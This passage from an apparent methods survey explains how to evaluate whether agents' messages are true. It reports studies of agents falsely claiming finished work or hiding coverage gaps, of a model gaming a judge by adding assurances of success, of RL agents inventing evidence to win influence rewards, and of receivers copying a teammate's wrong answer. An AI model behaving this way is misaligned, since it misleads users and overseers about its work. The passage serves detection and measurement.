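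In 77 of the 82 lost answers that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. They estimate that chance would produce about 20% agreement if each question had five plausible wrong answers. Some models noted the conflict before giving the sender's answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that a teammate had "oddly" picked the wrong film director, then chose the same one "for consistency".

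The researchers also had another model rewrite each message to reach the opposite conclusion. The accuracy of the final answers on HotpotQA was:

| Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Correct | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

Receivers followed the new conclusion in both directions. But the rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so a second version changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. On HotpotQA, this smaller change made GPT-4o-mini wrong on 9 of 81 questions it could otherwise answer and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrong on 10 of 80. Kimi K2.6 changed only 2 of 83 answers, which could be chance, and the three models together lost 1 of 113 database tasks. Much of a message's influence therefore seems to come from its supporting reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* reaches the same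 conclusion by removing either the answer or the reasoning from a message.

Another possible explanation is that receivers change their answers whenever they get a second chance to think. To test this, Gong and colleagues gave receivers the same two-step review with "N/A" in place of the message. They ran GPT-4o-mini on 400 HotpotQA questions. Among the questions with wrong drafts, the model answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it, a gap too large to be chance. Answering before reading the message did not protect receivers from being misled by it.

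Across all cases where receivers had evidence, showing them the message lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, a difference that could be zero. Messages corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Comparing average success with and without messages would have missed both effects.

### Correcting mistakes without losing correct answers

In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the two effects separately. Three agents first answer each question independently, and the researchers save their answers and reasoning. The researchers then pair the agents as sender and receiver and let the receiver revise its saved answer. They test every type of message from the same saved answers, so differences in the first attempt can't affect the comparison.

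The correction rate is the share of initially wrong receivers that end up right when the sender was right. The preservation rate is the share of initially correct receivers that stay right when the sender was wrong. With Qwen3-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the results were:

| What the receiver sees | Correction | Preservation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.90% | 98.28% | 52.59% |
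| Sender's answer only | 38.79% | 80.17% | 59.48% |
| Sender's answer and reasoning | 80.17% | 42.24% | 61.21% |

A receiver that always copied the sender would score 100% on correction and 0% on preservation, and one that never changed its answer would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the average is useful only alongside the two rates.

Adding the reasoning made the receiver far more likely to accept the sender's answer, whether it was correct or wrong. The average rose by less than 2 points, which could be chance. Telling the receiver to check the sender's claims step by step had the opposite effect. With the full message, preservation rose to 67.24% and correction fell to 56.90%, and the average was again almost unchanged. These results suggest that longer explanations mostly make a receiver more willing to change its answer and stricter instructions mostly make it less willing,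 without making it much better at judging when it should.

These results concern answers to questions, as do those of Gong and colleagues, Zhang and Emu, and most of those from Gazzaev and colleagues. None involves moving through a building, where a misled robot can see that the room is empty and turn back. Lorè and colleagues study actions, but their games have only two per round. *LatBridge* (2026) is closer to the example of the two robots. It swaps non-text messages between episodes of the same task type in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and finds that the receiver's performance depends on getting the right message. The procedure should also work for written messages between robots, but the error rates may differ.

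### Combining influence with truth

Swapping messages measures how much they influence the receiver, not whether they are true. If A writes that the key is in the kitchen when it is in the study, and B goes to the kitchen, the false message has had a large effect. A receiver that believes every message will get the highest possible influence score, even if half of the messages are false.

The evaluator therefore needs to combine the swap results with the claim verdicts from the earlier checks. For each of A's original messages, the evaluator checks the claim about the key against the world state when B reads it, then compares B's choices after that message with its choices after a control message. The original message counts as changing B's choice if B usually goes to the named room after reading it but usually goes elsewhere after the control.

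Suppose A sends 100 such messages, of which 80 are true and 20 are false:

| Claim about the key | Changed B's choice | Did not change B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60 (helped B) | 20 (ignored or unnecessary) |
| False | 15 (misled B) | 5 (ignored, rejected or harmless) |

A's grounding accuracy is 80%, and its messages changed B's choice 75% of the time. Neither figure shows that false messages misled B 15 times, or that true and false messages changed B's choice at the same rate (60 of 80 and 15 of 20). A receiver that followed 60 of the true messages but only 3 of the false ones would be better than B, even though its influence score would be lower, at 63%.

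The observation records help explain each group. A true message that changed nothing was probably unnecessary if B had already seen the key; otherwise, B probably ignored useful information. When a false message misled B, A's record shows whether A had relied on an outdated observation or had no evidence, and B's record shows whether B could have known the message was false. The result resembles the overridden answers that Gong and colleagues found only when B could have known this.

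If A writes "The red key is in the kitchen and the hall is empty", and only the first claim is false, swapping the whole message doesn't show which claim affected B. For messages with several claims, the evaluator can alter one claim at a time and compare each change in B's behaviour with the verdict on that claim. Unverifiable claims should have their own row in the table, because "I think someone moved the key upstairs" can send B to the wrong floor even if the evaluator can't tell from any log whether it is true.

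## False messages that sound right

Checking claims against a log takes work, so evaluators often compare an agent's message with a reference text instead, or ask a language model whether the message seems correct. Both methods can give a false message a high score, because a false message can look almost exactly like a true one.

### Scores that measure wording

Suppose B has moved the red key to the study, and the evaluator's reference text is "The red key is in the study." A simple overlap score is the share of a message's words that also appear in the reference. BLEU, the translation score, also counts matching sequences of two to four words.

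| Message | True? | Word overlap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red key is in the kitchen" | No | 6/7 = 86% | 0.81 |
| "The red key is not in the study" | No | 7/8 = 88% | 0.50 |
| "B moved the red one to the study" | Yes | 4/8 = 50% | 0 |

In the first message, 6 of 7 words match the reference, as do 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 four-word sequences. BLEU here is the fourth root of the product of these fractions: (6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) = 0.81. The only wrong word is the room, which B most needs to know, but BLEU gives it no more weight than "the". The true message scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

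Newer scores try to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|).

A value of 1 means the same direction. BERTScore, a popular variant, matches each word or word fragment with its most similar counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. Most words in the kitchen sentence have an identical counterpart in the study sentence, and "kitchen" and "study" are both rooms, so the average is likely to be high.

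Negation causes the same problem. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an embedding model scored a sentence's similarity to its paraphrase at 0.82 and to its negation at 0.94. In another, from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. These are single cases, but *Sentence Smith* (2025) edited sentences systematically and also found that embedding models handle negations and antonyms poorly. The models made the fewest errors when a word was replaced with a more general one.

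BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%. It also rates "4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%", partly because the model splits "3.56" into separate pieces. When the researchers changed the number in a sentence at random, BERTScore ranked the closest new number above the most distant one in 92% of cases. But when they compared pairs of different sentences, using changes such as an extra zero or a shifted date, it ranked the smaller change as more similar only 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A robot's message that reports the wrong tick would therefore lose very little of its score.

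Some software that supervises agents uses cosine similarity with a fixed cutoff, for example to check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of this kind that was already in use. It approved both the 15 faithful rewrites and the 56 that had changed the meaning. One rewrite changed an instruction from withholding a study drug to administering it, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96, far above the cutoff of 0.60. Similarity was worst at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should", which is a concern for scoring an agent's certainty words.

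Embeddings can still contain some information about truth. People usually negate a sentence by adding a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. Ordinary test sets therefore confuse changes in meaning with small changes in wording, which makes embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79–90% of the time. However, no single cutoff worked well for both lightly and heavily reworded texts, and each condition had only ten pairs.

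### What LangGround's similarity scores established

Direct evidence about places is scarcer, but an older system called LangGround is a useful case. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) trained teams of agents to search a grid for prey. The agents sent each other vectors of 256 numbers instead of words. To bring these vectors closer to English, the researchers had language models play the same game and saved the messages the models wrote in each situation. Training penalized each agent by 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the embedding of the sentence a language model had written in the same situation. To translate a vector into English, the system looked up the saved sentence with the closest embedding.

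The researchers report that this raised cosine similarity by 0.79 to 0.82 and BLEU by 0.42 to 0.52, depending on the task. They assumed that agents trained without reference sentences would score at chance, and did not measure them. In a further test, they left four prey locations out of training and then put the prey there:

| Prey location | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Location in the example message |
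|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.81 | 0.41 | (1,0) |
| (1,3) | 0.81 | 0.27 | (1,3) |
| (3,1) | 0.82 | 0.51 | (3,1) |
| (3,3) | 0.78 | 0.72 | (3,3) |

The example for (1,1) names the wrong square, yet its row has the same cosine similarity as the row for (1,3) and a higher BLEU score. Neither the single example per location nor the two averages show how often the agents named a wrong square.

High similarity was also partly a result of the setup. The agents trained on the same cosine measure later used to score them, and every translated message was fluent because it came from a list of sentences that a language model had written. Those sentences were not necessarily true, so agreement with them shows that an agent communicates roughly what a language model would in the same situation, not that it describes the grid correctly.

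The scores can still reveal a large failure. Cosine similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.19 when the researchers supplied reference sentences for only 25% of situations instead of all of them. Better evidence that the messages were useful comes from teams in which two LangGround agents worked with a language model they hadn't worked with before. In the harder version of the prey game, these teams needed 15.5 steps on average, compared with 20.0 for teams whose trained agents didn't communicate. In a search-and-rescue task, however, they were slower than teams whose agents' messages had no connection to English (23.2 steps against 20.3). Results also varied a lot between episodes. Li and colleagues could have checked whether the messages were true by comparing the coordinates in each one with the prey's position.

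### Reports of finished work

Suppose A writes "Both keys are now by the front door" when the blue key is still in the bedroom. This is false success, a report that a task is done when the system's state shows it is not. B will probably stop searching, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs the blue key.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks. In the first, tau2-bench, agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program checks whether the database ends in the state the task required. Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "unable". People checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5%.

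False successes made up 35.6% of the failures and honest failures 43.5%, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which often reasoned that a request must have succeeded instead of checking. This share was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks. The simulated customer in the telephone tasks could check the state independently, which may have discouraged false reports, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

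These percentages use failed runs as the denominator. Across all runs, false successes were much rarer, at 616 of 9,876 (6%). Someone who receives a message saying that a task is done would want to know how often such messages are false. About 7% of them were false if every successful run ended with such a message.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out tasks in simulated shopping, music, payment and other personal apps. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so its wording needs no interpretation, and programs test whether the apps ended up in the right state. Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success", as well as runs that ended without any status. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failures, or 75.8%. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. All four models are old, and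 the rate applies only to failures in which an agent gave a status, so it does not estimate how often current agents lie about their work or get it wrong.

### Why judges believed the reports

Advani also gave transcripts from tau2-bench to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The main measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when it read transcripts without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included and 0.63 in a version of the test that gave it the full task specification.

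Confident wording misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated the completeness of runs with language such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than that of runs in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani compared only failed runs, the judges still consistently found false successes more convincing than honest failures. But tone cannot be the whole explanation, since removing the closing message helped only a little. The judges probably also struggled to work out from a long transcript whether the right change had reached the database.

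Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54, but that score is weaker evidence than it seems. The test set contained only failed runs, half with false reports of success and half with honest reports of failure, and the judges again had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest score, 0.27, is more informative because it means the model tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures.

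A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people inspected the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier also relies on wording. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and shop tasks, and rewriting honest failures in a confident style changed both the classifier's and the judges' verdicts in 20–25% of cases. The classifier can help choose which runs to inspect, but an evaluator who can query the database should query it instead.

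Training on a judge's scores can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what software tools will return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

### Reports that the agent's own records contradict

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compare each agent's report with what the agent did, whether or not the result was correct. They gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the agent's tool output and counted a file as covered if it found even one line unique to that file.

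Under this generous rule, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered every file. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The researchers call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. A language model sorted the reports into these groups. Its task was much easier than that of Advani's judges, because the program had already established which files the agent had covered and the model only had to compare the report with that list.

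Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring an agent to delegate work to other agents generally improved coverage. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report omitted this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. The rates may be lower on easier work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

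Developers also track this problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding. OpenAI earlier tried to reduce false claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

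Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of coding agents' everyday reports, and 100 of the 162 affected reports contained two or more. To classify the errors, they examined 339 other claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what it achieved. In others, it had misreported the result of a check, credited work to the wrong file or version, or presented a guess about a cause as fact.

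Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. A judge looking for signs of effort would find many in both cases.

Yang and colleagues then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the work records, guided by their list of error types. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model had the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Telling the model what kinds of mismatch to look for therefore helps it catch unfaithful claims that it misses with the records alone.

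### Finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

An agent can also complete a task and fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent sees only camera images and receives no signal that an action has worked. It must end each episode with a report such as "success" or "open". One score records whether the house reached the required state, and the other also requires a correct report.

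| Model | Required state reached | State reached and reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL did the physical work about equally well, but their scores differed by 19.7 percentage points when scoring included the report. InternVL reached the required state in 399 episodes but never sent a report in 201 of them, usually because it kept moving until it ran out of steps.

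The gap between the two columns can be small even when a model often makes false reports. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is only 4.1 points because it rarely reached the required state and so had few successes to misreport, but it made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. For the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Such claims can't result from narrowly misjudging whether a task is complete.

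Telling the agents when an object was too far away or their path was blocked helped most of them complete more tasks, but did not always improve their reports. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its score for correctly reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points, partly because more episodes ended with no report.

Sometimes the environment gives the agent false information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of ordinary websites and on altered versions of them. In one type of alteration, the site returned a response indicating success but saved nothing. Six agents failed 70% of these runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received the forged response and said it was finished without checking the order. The forged responses don't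 account for every failure, because the same agents failed about 44% of tasks on the unaltered sites.

If an agent then reports that it has returned the item, the claim is false, but its observation record supports it. Evaluators need to check both that record and the database. With the record alone, they would miss the false claim, and with the database alone, they couldn't distinguish this agent from the VIGIL agents that claimed success without doing anything. The agent should reload the order page before reporting.

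Across all the altered sites, 54–85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Yin and colleagues point out that declaring a run finished is not always a claim of success, so these figures are at best a rough upper limit on the rate of false success claims.

### Raising the score by saying less or repeating others

Even a score based on the true state can rise without the messages getting better, most simply when they become vaguer. If the red key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, an agent that knows nothing is right 25% of the time when it names one room, 50% when it writes "the kitchen or the study", and 75% when it names three. The shuffled baseline rises by the same amount, so the score corrected for chance stays at zero.

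Hedging works differently because it can remove claims from the denominator. In the earlier test with 72 true and 18 false claims, accuracy was 80%. If the robots had put "maybe" in front of ten of the false claims and the extractor skipped hedged statements, accuracy would have been 72/80, or 90%. An agent deserves some credit for marking its doubtful claims, but the evaluator should give that credit by scoring the hedges. Some hedges also appear next to a firm promise. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real software, wrote that it "should start normally" and assured the user that it wouldn't hang, but it hung on the next attempt.

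Leaving things out can improve a score even more. The following figures from Smyth and colleagues are shares of each model's incomplete reviews:

| Model | False claim of a full review | Gap not mentioned | Misleading in either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest of the three if only false claims count. Claude Opus 5 does better when omissions count too, because it disclosed the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews. Detecting omissions, like measuring recall, requires a list of what the report must contain, which here includes any file the agent did not open.

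An agent can also raise its score by repeating its teammates' accurate claims. Suppose A makes ten claims from its own observations, six of them true, and repeats ten true claims that B has already sent. A's grounding accuracy is 16/20, or 80%, although only 60% of its first-hand claims are true. If B had been wrong, A would have spread the error and made it look as if two robots had seen the same thing. Scoring first-hand and relayed claims separately solves both problems, much as QUACK did for accusations based on testimony.

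### What happens when influence earns the reward

These habits matter more if the score is also a training reward. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to play a simplified version of Among Us, a hidden-role game like the one in QUACK. Before and after each message, the researchers recorded the probability that every surviving crew member gave to the true impostor. The speaker's reward was

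reward = (sum of these probabilities after the message) − (sum before it).

The crew members also trained to identify the impostor from what they had seen and read. With this training and the reward for speaking, they won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, although the reward contributed a relatively small part of the gain.

Trained agents named suspects directly and cited evidence, but they often made it up. In one game, the body of Player Purple lay in room (2,0). Player Green said that the body was in room (1,0) and that Red had killed Blue, but Blue was alive and spoke next. The crew voted out Red, who was the impostor. The reward depends only on whether listeners move towards the right conclusion, so invented evidence for a true accusation gets the same reward as equally convincing real evidence.

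The same reward would teach robot A to claim sightings it never had. Suppose the red key is in the study, and B puts the chance of that at 25%. "I saw the red key in the study" might raise B's estimate to 90% and earn A 0.65, even if A had never been in the study. "It may be in the study, but I haven't looked" might raise it to 50% and earn only 0.25. Over many episodes, A would lose reward for wrong guesses, but nothing would discourage it from inventing a sighting whenever it had another good reason to suspect the study.

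The reward may not be the only cause of the false evidence. Sarkar and colleagues note that small models may recall events poorly, and the untrained model also invented things. Another part of the training taught the agents to predict their next observation, which made their messages resemble real observations. This probably made invented evidence harder to recognise.

Crew members who had not seen the killing tended to support what others had said, which sometimes helped the impostor. When all the crew members trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote for whoever spoke, which was the impostor. This gave the crew nearly perfect win rates at first, and it also meant they made no false claims. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crew member's behaviour fixed during training, so that the others couldn't rely on everyone staying silent.

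### Signs and remedies

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence | High similarity to the reference, but a different room or number, or an added "not" | Extract the claim and compare each part with the state |
| False success | "Done", with no matching change in the database | Query the state after the report |
| Judge persuaded by tone | The verdict changes when someone rewrites the closing message in plainer words | Give the judge measured facts and a list of mismatches to look for |
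| Misleading confirmation from the environment | A success response, followed by the old value when the page reloads | Have the agent read the state again before it reports |
| Vagueness | Accuracy and the shuffled baseline rise together | Correct for the baseline and run a listener test |
| Hedging to avoid being scored | More claims with "maybe" or "should", and fewer checkable ones | Keep hedged claims and score their certainty |
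| Omission or silence | Fewer claims per message, or episodes that end without a report | List the required facts in advance and count missing reports |
| Repeating a teammate | The claim appears in an earlier message but not in the sender's own observations | Score first-hand and relayed claims separately |
| Invented evidence for a true conclusion | The conclusion matches the state, but the supporting claims do not | Check the evidence separately, and reward influence only when the sender's record supports the message |

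Before relying on a score, an evaluator can test it on several messages written about one known state. If A has seen the red key in the study, the set could include a plain true message, a paraphrase of it, a false version with only the room changed, a confident false message that mentions careful checking, and the vague but true "The red key is in the house." A score for truth should separate the true messages from the false ones however they are worded, and a score for informativeness should rank the vague message below the other true ones.

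More than one person should write these messages. Frias tried to fix the similarity check by also measuring word overlap. The revised check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) of 0.75 on one set of texts, but only 0.53, close to guessing, on a set from a separate writing session.

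## Checking the automatic score against human annotators

An automatic grounding score can be wrong because the extractor misreads a message or the checker reaches the wrong verdict. Confident wording can also mislead a language model judge. To find out how often these errors happen, evaluators have people repeat both steps by hand on a sample of messages.

### What annotators see and decide

Annotators need the message, the conversation before it, the simulator's log and the sender's observation record, but they shouldn't get everything at once. Someone who already knows that the red key is in the study may read "it's in there" more generously than the words allow. The following order avoids this:

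1. Show the annotator the message and the conversation before it. Have them list every claim the message makes.
2. Show them the extractor's list. Have them mark claims that the message doesn't make and claims that the extractor missed.
3. Open the log, but hide the automatic verdicts. Have them mark each claim true, false or unverifiable.
4. Open the sender's observation record. Have them decide whether it supports each claim.
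5. Have a second person do all of this independently. A third person can settle disagreements, but the evaluator should keep the original answers.

Annotators need separate questions about the extraction and the verdict because one can be correct when the other is wrong. Suppose agent A truthfully writes "The red key isn't in the kitchen" and the extractor drops the "not". The program looks up "the red key is in the kitchen" and correctly marks it false. An annotator who sees only the extracted claim and the log will confirm that verdict, and A will lose a point for a true statement.

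Annotators should first decide whether the message makes a claim, and give a verdict on the claim only if it does. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ordered their questions in a similar way in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where 45 scientists rated criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of scientific papers. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had judged it correct, and its evidence only if they had also judged it at least marginally significant. They needed 469 hours for 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. Looking up a key in a log is faster, but even at two minutes per claim, labelling 300 claims twice would take 20 hours.

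### Agreement beyond chance

If two careful people often disagree about a claim, their labels are a poor standard for judging a program. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 claims:

| | Annotator 2: true | Annotator 2: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: true** | 80 | 4 |
| **Annotator 1: false** | 6 | 10 |

They agree on 90 claims, but they would agree on many even if they labelled at random. Annotator 1 marks 84% of claims true and annotator 2 marks 86%, so chance agreement is 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.745. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula used earlier for the shuffled baseline:

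kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) cites a convention that treats values above 0.8 as strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

Kappa can be very low when one label is rare, even if annotators agree on most claims. Suppose two annotators check 100 claims. They agree that 90 are true, and each marks a different five of the remaining ten as false. They agree on 90% of the claims, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, had this problem when it compared language model judges with people. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for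 two types of violation that hardly ever occurred.

Some researchers prefer other statistics for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its main results and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it gives 0.80 for both of the examples above. That is too kind to the second pair of annotators, who never once agreed that a claim was false, when false claims are what the evaluator wants to count. It is more informative to report agreement on the "false" label separately:

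agreement on "false" = 2 × (claims both marked false) ÷ (false labels from annotator 1 + false labels from annotator 2).

This gives 20/30, or 67%, for the first pair and zero for the second. A better remedy is to give annotators more false claims to label.

### Sampling enough false claims

Suppose the checker has flagged 150 of 1,000 claims as false and passed the other 850. The evaluator draws 100 flagged claims and 200 that passed, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about 45 flagged claims. Annotators find that 71 of the 100 flagged claims and 3 of the 200 passed claims are false.

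Flagged claims make up a third of this sample but only 15% of the test, so each group has to count in proportion to its share of the test:

estimated false rate = 0.15 × 71/100 + 0.85 × 3/200 = 11.9%.

Leaving out these weights overstates how often the checker catches false claims and understates how often it passes true ones. Without the weights, it caught 96% of the 74 false claims in the sample and passed 87% of the 226 true claims. With the weights, the figures are 89% and 95%.

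### What QUACK's validation established

Yuan and colleagues validated the pipeline behind QUACK, their hidden-role game, against human judgment. A person checked 200 random claims and confirmed for 199 of them that the player had made the claim and that the verdict matched the log. A person also listed every claim in 20 random statements, and the extractor had found 220 of the 223 claims.

The 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with these samples, are about 97–100% for the first figure and 96–100% for the second. These are excellent results. They are also hard to square with another test in the same paper, in which Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the extractor for 30 games and everything else stayed the same:

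| | GPT-5.5 as extractor | Claude Opus 4.7 as extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Crew truthfulness | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| Spatial hallucination | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Impostors' deception rate | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| Strictly unsupported accusations | 10.9% | 9.5% |

Claude found 19% more claims than GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 missed only 3 of 223 claims, there were about 61 claims per game, so roughly ten of the claims Claude found in each game are unexplained.

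Claude may have split statements into smaller claims than the human annotator did. Under the prompt, a route counts as one claim, so listing each room on it separately would produce several claims where the annotator counted one. Claude may also have included vague or implied statements that the prompt excludes, or misread some statements. The 20 validated statements may also have been unusual. They contained 11 claims each, whereas GPT-5.5 found about 6 per statement in these games, assuming one statement for each of the roughly ten extraction calls per game.

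Finer splitting alone probably doesn't explain why the share of false claims rose so much. If the number of spatial claims also grew by 19%, and the verdicts on the original ones stayed the same, about 70% of the extra claims would have to be false. A share that high looks more like misreading, perhaps of the times the claims referred to. But it's also possible that GPT-5.5 skipped awkward statements that were more likely to be wrong. Annotators could test this by labeling the claims that only one of the two models extracted, without knowing which model it was.

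The result of 199 out of 200 is also weaker evidence for the accuracy of false verdicts than of true ones. If about 15% of the sampled claims had a false verdict, the annotator checked only 30 false verdicts. If all 30 were right, the confidence interval for their accuracy would run from 88% to 100%. If the one error was among them, it would run from 83% to just under 100%. Near misses are so rare that the sample may have contained none. Yet the hallucination and deception rates are made up of these less common verdicts.

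### Correcting a rate for checker errors

Once annotators have measured how often a checker errs, the evaluator can correct the rate it reports. Suppose the checker flags 15% of claims as false. It catches 90% of false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true ones (its specificity). The flagged claims are a mixture of real catches and false alarms. If f is the true share of false claims, then

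flagged share = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f).

Solving for f gives

f = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 11.8%.

In a test with 1,000 claims, about 118 would be false, and the checker would flag 106 of them. It would also flag 44 of the 882 true claims, so about 29% of the 150 flagged claims would be true.

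This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language model judges. Lee and colleagues point out that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, it is too high if fewer than a third of the claims are false, which makes accurate agents look worse than they are. It is too low if more than a third are false, so very inaccurate agents look better than they are.

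The corrected rate has a wider margin of error, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + f² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m + (1 − f)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/r] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

where p is the flagged share, n is the number of claims scored, and m and r are the numbers of false and true claims that annotators labelled. With 1,000 scored claims, 100 labelled false ones and 200 labelled true ones, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is 7.6–15.9%. The interval for the uncorrected 15% is narrower, at 12.8–17.2%, but it is centred on the wrong number.

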